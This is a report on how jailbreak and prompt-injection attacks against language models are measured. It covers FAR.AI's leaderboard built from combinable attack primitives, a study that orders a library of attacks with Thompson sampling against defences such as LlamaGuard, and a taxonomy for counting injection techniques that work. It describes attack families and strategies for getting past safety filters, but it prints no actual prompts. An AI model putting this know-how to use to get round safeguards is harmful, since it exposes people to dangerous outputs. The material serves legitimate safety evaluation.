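Which attacks count as different depends on the taxonomy. Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play in the same family as requests with an innocent-looking context, such as academic research, while MLCommons puts them in separate families. A team that ran one attack from each family would test both if it used the MLCommons taxonomy, but might test only one if it used the other.

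## FAR.AI's leaderboard and sampling from combined attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, builds its whole test from combined attacks, which fit poorly into the MLCommons taxonomy. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, FAR.AI lists 67 techniques, combines them by rule, runs a sample of the combinations, and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by sampling combinations in the same way.

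### Building attacks from 67 parts

FAR.AI calls the 67 techniques primitives and gives each one of four roles:

| Role | Number | What it does | How many per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example inside a story or a document to complete | One |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a persona or a claim of authority | Any number |
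| Transform | 17 | Changes how the content appears, for example by encoding it | At most one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply | At most one |

If every combination were valid, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about 6 billion. FAR.AI excludes combinations whose parts can't work together, which leaves hundreds of millions.

The limit of one transform removes all the ordered pairs of transforms from the first section's worked example. FAR.AI adopted it because chained transforms tend to produce prompts that the model can't read, though a more capable model might be able to read some.

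Most of the primitives come from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI usually rewrites them, because it expects developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. But *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI post from May 2026, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Every primitive is static, meaning the target's replies never affect the attack's wording. A language model may rewrite a prompt once in advance, but it can't revise the prompt after a refusal. FAR.AI acknowledges that adaptive attacks can work better on the most resistant models, but left them out because a separate search against each model would cost too much across so many attacks and requests.

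### The sample and the three stages

FAR.AI drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, also spread evenly, by favouring the primitives that usually work and leaving out the weak ones. The targets were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI divides its 360 harmful requests, which it calls attacker goals, equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose.

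A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of a domain's goals, or 54 of 72. Running all 1,500 variants on every goal and model would take 2.16 million tests. FAR.AI instead drops weak candidates early, treating each combination of variant, model and domain separately:

1. The variant runs on 8 of the domain's goals and advances if it works on at least 4.
2. It runs on 24 different goals and advances if it works on at least 12.
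3. It runs on all 72 goals and must work on at least 54.

The first stage takes 240,000 tests, a ninth of the full number. Its low threshold rarely removes a good candidate. A variant that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing, compared with about 6% for one that works on 20%.

The judge probably causes more misses than the early stages do. It consists of three automated evaluators, which check that the answer complies, stays on the subject and contains enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 human-labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, even a variant that worked on every goal would have a measured ASR of about 76%, barely above the threshold.

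In biology the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, so a variant that worked every time would average 67% and fail. The judge may undercount strong variants by less than this if it mostly misses borderline answers. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

### Results on four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
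|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI also sent each plain request ten times, the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer on 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. The attacks therefore account for nearly all the failures.

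The $58 is the average cost of finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one of the five domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the launch announcement, presents it as enough for an attack that works "across every domain we tested", but neither the random nor the expert variants included a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

The two models that resisted the attacks seem to have done so in different ways. Anthropic's interface blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote an answer. OpenAI's interface blocked most biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but at most a fifth of requests in the other domains, so in those domains the model itself usually refused.

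All the goals are harmful, so a system that also blocked harmless questions would not lose points on this test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that credits systems for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

### What 1,000 failures rule out

Suppose a share p of all the random variants FAR.AI could have drawn are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 independent draws include none of them is (1 − p)^1000. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 0.004%, but if p were 0.1%, it would be 37%, so finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws would be unsurprising.

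The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance of no successes exactly 5%. For n draws, this gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%, so FAR.AI can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 of its random variants would pass as universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 draws without a success.

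If the space held only 100 million equally likely variants, 0.3% of them would still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound is also much looser for each core strategy. Each had about 43 random variants, so the rule of three limits its success rate only to about 7%. A model that failed badly against a few specific combinations within one strategy could easily get a perfect score.

### The cost formula

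The $58 and $278 are simple averages: FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so *AI Security Leaderboard* also models someone who works through the variants in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker tries each variant on 8 requests and continues only if at least 4 succeed. Confirming that a variant is universal takes 103 tries in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable reliability. The expected cost is:

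cost = c × [8 + 95s] × (V / W) × R

- c is the average price of one try.
- s is the average chance that a variant passes the first screen, after which it needs 95 more tries.
- V is the number of variants.
- W adds up, over all variants, the chance that each passes both the screen and the confirmation. V / W is then the average number of variants the attacker goes through.
- R is a correction for near-duplicates.

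The results by domain are:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The launch announcement gives a cost of only $24 to break Grok 4.5 on cyber, apparently because it uses the simple average. The dollar figures depend heavily on the method, but the models stayed in the same order when FAR.AI varied the size of the screen, the threshold for "universal" and several other settings. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

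To calculate R, FAR.AI first measures how similar each pair of variants is: the number of primitives they share, divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores primitives that every variant contains. If w is a variant's chance of passing both tests and ρ is the similarity of variants u and v, then:

R = Σ wᵤwᵥρᵤᵥ / Σ wᵥ²

The sum in the numerator covers all pairs, including each variant paired with itself. If two equally effective variants use four primitives between them and share two, their similarity is 0.5, so R = (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.5, and the estimated cost rises by half. For ten equally effective attacks, R ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical.

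FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate weaknesses do. That reasoning is sensible for measuring how much a developer has to fix, but harder to justify for measuring an attacker's effort. If ten of 1,000 variants work, an attacker who draws at random will try about 100 on average to find one that works, whether or not the ten are alike.

When no variant works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with 3, following the rule of three, which means an attacker would try at least 333 variants on average. The $14,200 is the resulting lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay far less. If 0.3% of variants worked, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first 35.

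The $14,200 figure may be too high. FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who skips the screen and tries every variant 103 times. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening made the search roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper. The formula gives equal costs with and without screening only if nearly every variant passes the screen, which seems unlikely for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If almost none passed, the bound for an attacker who screens would be about $1,100.

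The bound is also the same for every model and domain with no successes, even though the models' prices differ, so it doesn't indicate which of the two resistant models is harder to break. The success counts are stronger evidence than the dollar figures, because the difference between 63 successes in 1,000 on one model and none on another is far too large to be chance.

### Why the bound doesn't cover a skilled attacker

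The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate for one particular way of drawing attacks. The expert used the same 67 primitives, but 77% of the expert's variants were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's choices therefore made each variant about 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

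Suppose one random variant in 1,000 works on a new model. A random sample of 1,000 variants would contain no working ones 37% of the time. If expertise raised the success rate 26-fold, as it did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert would find about 13 universal jailbreaks in 500 tries.

This makes the expert's 500 failures on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol valuable evidence. But the rule of three doesn't strictly apply, because one person chose the attacks deliberately instead of drawing them independently. Another expert might have chosen differently, and this one didn't adjust the variants to any model or domain.

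FAR.AI concludes that expertise improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Its evidence is that the two methods' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. This shows that the same domains were weak under both methods, but it doesn't rule out that the expert found new kinds of weakness within a domain. The expert also had little chance to find any, being limited to the same primitives as the random search.

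Attackers outside the test have no such limit. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is a minimum standard because it excludes adaptive attacks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute's testers broke every system they tried, though some took hours. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after the problem was addressed, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

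FAR.AI therefore turns its list into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no readily discoverable attack of these types should reliably get dangerous help from a model. A model that fails can be broken with mostly public techniques that need few resources, and other companies already use defences that stop them. A pass is much less informative, because attackers can use methods that aren't on the list.

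### Newer models

All four models now have newer versions, but a newer version isn't always harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

Grok seems to have improved since then. In August, the security company F5 (2026), using its own attacks and scoring, agreed with FAR.AI that Claude Fable 5 was the most secure model and Grok 4.5 the least. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now rank the later Grok 4.7 third.

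Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from November 2026 for successors to two of the other models. The chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the figures for biological weapons are 6.2% and 3.3%. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because an average doesn't show whether any single attack is universal.

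### Whether new jailbreaks are old parts recombined

A list of parts is most useful if new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of known techniques. A team could then keep the list fairly short and sample from it instead of implementing every published jailbreak.

In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that recombining attacks works. They designed a small programming language in which an attack is a chain of operations on text, such as rewording a request and then encoding it. Their system started with 22 known attacks. In each round, it gave a language model 15 examples, used the model to generate 20 new chains, and tested each valid chain on five harmful requests. It then added the chains that scored above average to the pool of examples for later rounds.

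The system produced 15,891 new attacks for six now-obsolete models. About one in six, or 2,656, had an estimated attack success rate of at least 40%, and a few exceeded 90% on GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet. These estimates are rough, since 40% means two successes in five and the judge matched human verdicts only 78% of the time. The best attacks on one model rarely worked as well on the others, so a team couldn't have searched on one model and relied on the same attacks for the rest.

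Doumbouya and colleagues also ran the search with only two general-purpose operations in place of the named techniques. The attacks it found were much less successful, even though those two operations can express anything the named techniques can. Starting from known techniques therefore seems to help a search find successful attacks.

None of this shows that most of the jailbreaks people invent are recombinations. The language can express every attack that rewrites text, including entirely original ones, because one of its general-purpose operations can run any code. FAR.AI's 385 working variants on Grok 4.5 show that old parts are enough to break a weak model, but they don't show that attackers will use only old parts. Iyer and colleagues started from published attacks but didn't try to rebuild them from known parts.

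A more direct test would be to fix a list of parts on some date and then try to rebuild later jailbreaks from it. If many of them needed a part that wasn't on the list, sampling more combinations wouldn't help, because the rule of three applies only to jailbreaks that the listed parts can make. The team would have to add the missing part, and each new augmentation would roughly double the number of possible combinations.

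## Ordering a fixed attack library under a limited budget

FAR.AI's expert found working attacks many times as often as its random sampler, using the same parts, so good choices can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, tests whether a program can make such choices automatically. For each request, the program picks which attacks from a fixed, ready-to-run library to try first, second and third.

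### Success@K

Suppose a library holds N attacks and a red team can try at most K of them on each harmful request. A scheduling policy orders the attacks. The team runs them in that order and moves to the next request after the first success or after K failures. Success@K is the share of requests on which one of the first K attacks succeeded.

If the first attack breaks 40 of 100 requests, the second breaks 25 of the remaining 60, and the third breaks 5 of the remaining 35, then Success@1 is 40%, Success@2 is 65% and Success@3 is 70%. Swapping the first two attacks could change Success@1 but not Success@2, because the same two attacks run either way.

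If attacks succeeded independently of each other, with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the expected result would be:

Success@K = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

The best choice would then be the K attacks with the highest success rates. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) uses the same formula for search engines, whose users read down a list of results until they find one worth opening.

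Real attacks overlap, though. Suppose attacks A and B both work on the same 60 requests out of 100, and attack C works on 30 of the others. A team that can run only two attacks and chooses them by ASR would run A and B and succeed on 60 requests, while A and C would succeed on 90.

### Three signals and four policies

The researchers compare three sources of information about which attack to try: each attack's ASR in earlier tests without added defences, a language model's judgement of which attacks suit the request, and feedback, meaning the results on earlier requests in the current test.

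| Policy | Past ASR | Language model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR sort | Yes | No | No |
| LLM sort | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ASR sort uses the same order for every request, with the highest past ASR first.

For LLM sort, the researchers gave each attack's code to GPT-4o, which wrote a summary of how the attack works and hints about when it is likely to succeed. A scheduler language model then reads the new request, a description of the target, and every attack's summary and past ASR, and ranks the whole library with a reason for each position. The scheduler is instructed to prioritize the match between attack, request and target, to use past ASR as supporting evidence, and to avoid placing near-duplicates at the top, which should help with the overlap problem above.

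The combined policy adjusts the language model's ranking using feedback. Thompson sampling uses feedback without a language model, and needs a longer explanation.

### How Thompson sampling works

Thompson sampling is a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines (once called one-armed bandits) by playing them. Trying a new machine gives the gambler information but uses up a play that could have gone to the best machine found so far. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors face a similar choice between treatments.

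The policy keeps a beta distribution for each attack, which represents how likely different values of its true success rate are. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β). The starting values are:

α = 1 + 5 × past ASR

β = 1 + 5 × (1 − past ASR)

The 5 is the prior strength. It gives the past ASR the same weight as five new results, however many tests the past ASR came from. The 1 is a smoothing term that gives even an attack with a past ASR of zero some chance of selection.

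For each new request, the policy draws a random value from every attack's distribution and tries the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest. A success adds 1 to that attack's α, and a failure adds 1 to its β. The distributions of attacks that the team didn't run stay the same.

An attack with a past ASR of 0.8 starts at Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71, and an attack with a past ASR of 0.6 starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. If these are the only two attacks, the weaker attack initially goes first on about 27% of requests. After the stronger attack fails three times, it drops to Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.50, and the weaker attack goes first on about 62% of requests.

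Always choosing the attack with the highest mean can leave a better one undiscovered, though it is simpler. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Choosing by mean would keep selecting the first and never reveal whether the third is better. Thompson sampling chooses the third about 18% of the time and almost never chooses the second, which is very unlikely to be the best.

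### The experiment

The library consists of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues implemented with Jailbreak Foundry. Three of that system's four authors also worked on this experiment. The requests come from JailbreakBench, K is 5, and the targets are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the GPT-6 series now listed in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*.

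The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 with three added defences, one at a time:

- Backtranslation infers from the model's answer what the user was really asking for, which can expose a disguised request.
- SmoothLLM sends several slightly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, because some attacks stop working when their wording changes.
- LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

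The defences were chosen to work in different ways because each should weaken different attacks. If a defence cut every attack's success rate by the same proportion, the old order would still be the best.

The table gives Success@1 and then Success@5, as percentages. Results for the two policies that use feedback depend on the order of the requests, so their figures are averages over five orders.

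| Target | ASR sort | LLM sort | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
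| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

On the undefended models, the policies' Success@5 differs by at most three points. The percentages are all whole numbers, so there were probably about 100 requests, and a gap of about three requests could easily be chance. A team with good past results for the system it is testing could simply sort the attacks by ASR.

### Outdated rankings behind a new defence

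ASR sort's Success@5 fell from 77% without a defence to 19% behind LlamaGuard. With LlamaGuard in place, the attack with the highest past ASR was no longer among the ten most effective. The most effective attack was now the one ranked seventh by past ASR, which ASR sort never tried because it had only five tries per request.

ASR sort ran an average of 4.55 of its five allowed attacks per request behind LlamaGuard. Together with the success figures, this implies that the first two attacks broke 4% of requests, the third broke another 15%, and the fourth and fifth broke none of the requests that reached them.

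The combined policy reached 34.6% with the same attacks and number of tries. This 15.6-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the combined policy and LLM sort is smaller and less certain.

The choice of policy also affects how effective the defence looks. LlamaGuard lowered Success@5 by 58 points under ASR sort but by 45 under the combined policy. The difference is larger for Backtranslation on the first try, where Success@1 fell by 24 points under ASR sort and by 5 under the combined policy. A company that tested a new filter using last year's ranking could conclude that the filter stopped most attacks when it had mainly stopped the ones at the top of the list.

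An average over the whole library can hide this kind of change. The researchers scored each request's difficulty as the share of the 30 attacks that failed on it, then compared the scores with LlamaGuard to those from the undefended tests. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was 0.083. The difference between their averages can't exceed this distance, so the mean ASR of the 30 attacks cannot have fallen by more than 8.3 points. Success within five tries fell by 58 points because the defence weakened the most successful attacks the most.

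The language model helped when defences were in place even though its prompt describes only the target model, so it can't have predicted which attacks would get past LlamaGuard. It may have helped by matching attacks to requests, or by putting varied attacks near the top so that they were less likely to fail together. Adding a description of the defence to the prompt would be an easy next experiment.

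Feedback can correct an old ranking, but this may take many requests. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, a poorly chosen starting distribution delayed learning. The prior strength of 5 limits this problem, because a few failures are enough to demote an attack. A higher value would make results steadier when the old ranking was right, but would slow correction when it was wrong.

Each defence also stayed the same throughout a test. If a company changed its filters partway through, the policy would keep counting results from the old system. Russo and colleagues suggest using only the most recent results or gradually giving older ones less weight. Either method keeps the policy exploring, so it can detect when an attack starts or stops working.

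### Starting without past results

A team with a new library or a new model may have no past ASRs. The researchers repeated the tests on the undefended models without them. ASR sort then becomes a random order, Thompson sampling starts every attack at the same distribution, and the language model has only the descriptions. The table shows Success@5:

| Target | Random order | LLM sort | Thompson sampling | Combined |
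|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 74% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 55% | 64% | 61% |

On GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling did best, and it also beat the combined policy at one and three tries. Still, its 64% was well below the 77% that ASR sort reached with past results. Feedback and descriptions recovered most, but not all, of the missing information.

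The 19% for random order is probably less reliable than it looks. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, random order broke 15% of requests on the first try and 72% within three. If the researchers had reshuffled the 30 attacks for each request, a first-try rate of 15% would imply at most about 40% within three tries. They seem to have shuffled the library once and used that order for every request, with a weak attack first and a much stronger one soon after. The order used on GPT-5.2 may also have put a weak attack first by chance. Repeating the test with many random orders would show how much of LLM sort's 36-point advantage comes from the descriptions.

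The scheduler's prompt also includes the attacks' names. The language model may have learned about some of these published attacks in training, so its ranking may depend partly on past results after all. It would not have this advantage with attacks a team invented itself.

Learning from feedback also helped in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026), where bandit methods chose among 70 jailbreaks better than uniform random selection did.

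### When exploration wastes tries

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling lowered first-try success from 92% to 86.2%. The past ranking already put an excellent attack first, so starting with a different one was likely to do worse. On Gemma-4-26B, first-try success fell further, from 59% to 49.8%. Russo and colleagues warn that Thompson sampling suits problems that need a lot of exploration and that greedier methods usually do better on other problems.

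The gap between the two policies mostly disappears with more tries. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both reached 99% within five tries. Exploration therefore matters most to a team that can make only one or two tries per request, or that loses access to the target after a few failures.

A short test also gives the policy little to learn from. Over 100 requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling ran about 122 attacks, an average of about four per attack in the library. On GPT-5.2 it ran about 253. Testing on a request stops at the first success, so the policy learns least about the other attacks when the top one works well. Russo and colleagues similarly argue that a gambler with too little time to play every machine should settle for the best of the first few.

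With so few results, luck in the early requests can affect the whole test. Across the five request orders, Thompson sampling's Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 points, depending on the target, while the combined policy's varied by at most 2. Two teams that each ran Thompson sampling once behind SmoothLLM could get results 8 points apart, even with the same system, attacks and requests.

### Whether the scheduler saves tokens

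The researchers say that better ordering raises success and lowers the cost of the attacks, and that caching offsets much of the language model's cost. A cache stores the part of a prompt that stays the same from one request to the next, such as the attack descriptions, so that the provider can process it more cheaply. These are the average tokens per request:

| Target | Attacks, ASR sort | Attacks, Thompson | Attacks, combined | Scheduler, combined | Scheduler tokens not cached |
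|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,366 | 813 | 1,446 | 11,242 | 1,222 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 7,979 | 7,210 | 8,175 | 12,229 | 1,109 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,535 | 2,426 | 2,446 | 11,885 | 1,222 |
| With Backtranslation | 4,290 | 4,341 | 2,715 | 9,338 | 1,064 |
| With SmoothLLM | 4,563 | 3,987 | 5,001 | 11,121 | 1,179 |
| With LlamaGuard | 13,321 | 11,557 | 10,731 | 11,817 | 1,209 |

The combined policy's scheduler used more tokens than its attacks did in all six settings, although 89% to 91% of the tokens it read came from the cache. In three settings, the policy didn't reduce attack tokens compared with ASR sort. On undefended GPT-5.2, it saved 1,089 attack tokens per request, but the scheduler read 1,222 uncached tokens, so the policy used more than ASR sort even without counting cached tokens. Thompson sampling saved 1,109 attack tokens without calling a language model.

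A fairer comparison also takes account of the number of requests broken. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth as much as others and all other tokens cost the same. Dividing the total cost by Success@5 gives the cost of each broken request, in full-price tokens:

| Target | ASR sort | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4,600 | 3,100 | 5,900 |
| With Backtranslation | 6,900 | 7,000 | 6,900 |
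| With LlamaGuard | 70,100 | 45,500 | 37,600 |

The language model was worth its cost when the target was behind LlamaGuard, where the old ranking was badly wrong, but it wasted tokens on the undefended model. Real prices could raise or lower these figures. A team could use a cheap model as the scheduler, but the scheduler also has to write a reason for each of 30 positions, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

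Neither table includes the attempts needed to measure the past ASRs. Running all 30 attacks on 50 requests would take 1,500 attempts, while a five-try test on 100 requests takes at most 500. A team that already has past results from earlier tests can reuse them with little extra work, but one that had to produce them first would probably do better to start with Thompson sampling and learn which attacks work as it went.

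K also counts every attack as one try, although some of the 30 call the target several times. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success measure that discounts for the steps used. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that conversation attacks vary in how much they depend on extra turns and retries.

A team that wants to save tokens could sort attacks by success rate divided by token use. Suppose attack A works 60% of the time and uses 6,000 tokens, while attack B works 40% of the time and uses 1,000. If they are independent, Success@2 is 76% in either order. Running A first uses 6,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 6,400 tokens on average, while running B first uses 1,000 + 0.6 × 6,000 = 4,600. None of the four policies accounts for token use. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling ran more attacks per request than ASR sort but used 40% fewer tokens, apparently because it happened to try attacks that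 use fewer tokens each.

### What stopping at the first success leaves unmeasured

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ASR sort ran an average of 1.14 attacks per request, so it left almost 29 of the 30 untested. A developer who blocked the top attack would have little idea what Success@5 would be afterwards.

The results are also a poor source of ASRs for the next test, because an attack in fourth place runs only on requests that the first three failed to break. Those requests are likely to be harder than average, so the attack's measured ASR may be much lower than it would be on all the requests. For ordering attacks, though, its success rate on those harder requests is more useful, because a fourth attack adds nothing on requests that the first three have already broken.

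Using earlier results to decide which attacks to retry also biases the measured ASR. Suppose an attack works half the time, and a policy drops it if the first try fails but tries it once more if the first succeeds. The measured ASR is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the policy stops collecting the data that could correct an unlucky first try. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of this bias for a common family of bandit algorithms and finds that it also distorts ordinary confidence intervals.

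The measured rate can also be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that stopping when results look good, or picking the option that looks best, biases the rate upward. A team that reports the top attack's ASR from a scheduled test may therefore overstate it. Running every attack on a reserved set of requests, regardless of the scheduler's recommendations, would give unbiased ASRs for the next ranking.

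If the judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful, the request counts as broken and no other attack runs on it. Thompson sampling then makes the same attack more likely to go first on later requests, so it could come to favour attacks whose answers the judge misclassifies. The researchers don't name their judge, so its error rates are unknown.

Finally, Success@5 applies only to a team with five tries. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts how many strategies an evaluator tries before the first jailbreak and plots the share of requests broken at each budget. The curve shows whether more tries are likely to help. With the combined policy, Success@K on GPT-5.2 behind Backtranslation rose only from 66% at three tries to 67% at five, so a team could stop at three and lose almost nothing. Without a defence, it rose from 73.8% to 79.8% over the same range and might have kept rising. Even a complete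 curve doesn't show how many attacks work on a request, because it records only the first success. A team that wants to know how many techniques succeed has to keep testing after that.

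## Counting how many different techniques work

Technique coverage counts how many different techniques an attack tool can make work, rather than how often it succeeds. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) use it in *AUTOPI* to compare their own tool, AutoPI, with three others. Their November paper is about prompt injection against agents, not jailbreaks. An attack succeeds when planted instructions make the agent do what the attacker wants, such as sending someone a phishing link.

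The reasoning behind coverage also applies to jailbreaks, because it depends only on attackers being free to choose their technique, but the numbers from injection tests don't apply. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's safety training, while an injection has to override the instructions of a user or of the company running the application, so a technique may do well at one and badly at the other. Success is also easier to check in the main injection tests, where a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. In a jailbreak test, a single false positive by the judge could add a technique that never worked to the count.

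### The taxonomy and the metric

AutoPI counts techniques using a taxonomy that the same two researchers published in October as *PIAtlas*. It sorts injections by how the text is built and ignores what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the model. Each of the six classes changes one part of the text while the request stays the same:

| Part of the text that the class changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
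|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source (structural spoofing) | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a filter or person can read it (obfuscation) | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply (social engineering) | 7 | 32 |
| The situation or the model's role (scenario framing) | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response (output coercion) | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 34 | 132 |

Some of these techniques, including personas, originated in jailbreak research. Unlike the MLCommons taxonomy, PIAtlas lets one attack have several labels.

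Coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques that appear in at least one successful attack, so those that were tried but never worked don't count. Suppose there are 34 techniques. One attacker breaks 900 of 1,000 scenarios using a single technique, and another breaks only 34 but uses a different technique each time. The first has an ASR of 90% but covers 3% of the techniques, while the second has an ASR of 3.4% and covers all of them.

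### The weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis argue for coverage on the grounds that a system is only as robust as its weakest class. Let C be the set of all classes and S the classes that an evaluation tested. R(c) is the share of scenarios in which the target survives an attacker who tries as hard as possible but uses only class c. Then:

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Adding a class to the test can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If a model survives 90% of scenarios against one class, 85% against a second and 40% against a third, a team that tests only the first two will report a minimum of 85%.

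Even the minimum safety rate over all the classes can overstate safety, because different classes may break different scenarios. If one class breaks 30 scenarios out of 100 and another breaks 20 different ones, the minimum is 70%, but only 50% of the scenarios hold against an attacker who can use both.

Damianakis and Psounis take an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. On the same scenarios, it survived only 36% of the time when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so a thorough search would have done at least as well as the restricted one. The general attacker seems to have used too many of its attempts on other techniques.

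Damianakis and Psounis write that adaptive testing has repeatedly overturned reassuring results from fixed attack sets. The Gemini figures show that an attacker can adapt to its target and still miss the best technique.

The argument supports testing every class, but coverage doesn't measure R(c), only whether an attack from each class ever succeeded. Suppose every class breaks one scenario in 1,000 on one model and 500 in 1,000 on another. Both models have 100% class coverage, though the second is far less secure. Damianakis and Psounis present the inequality as an illustration and recommend reporting results for each class as well. To estimate the minimum, a team would have to run a separate search restricted to each class, as Google did for one technique.

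### When ASR and coverage disagree

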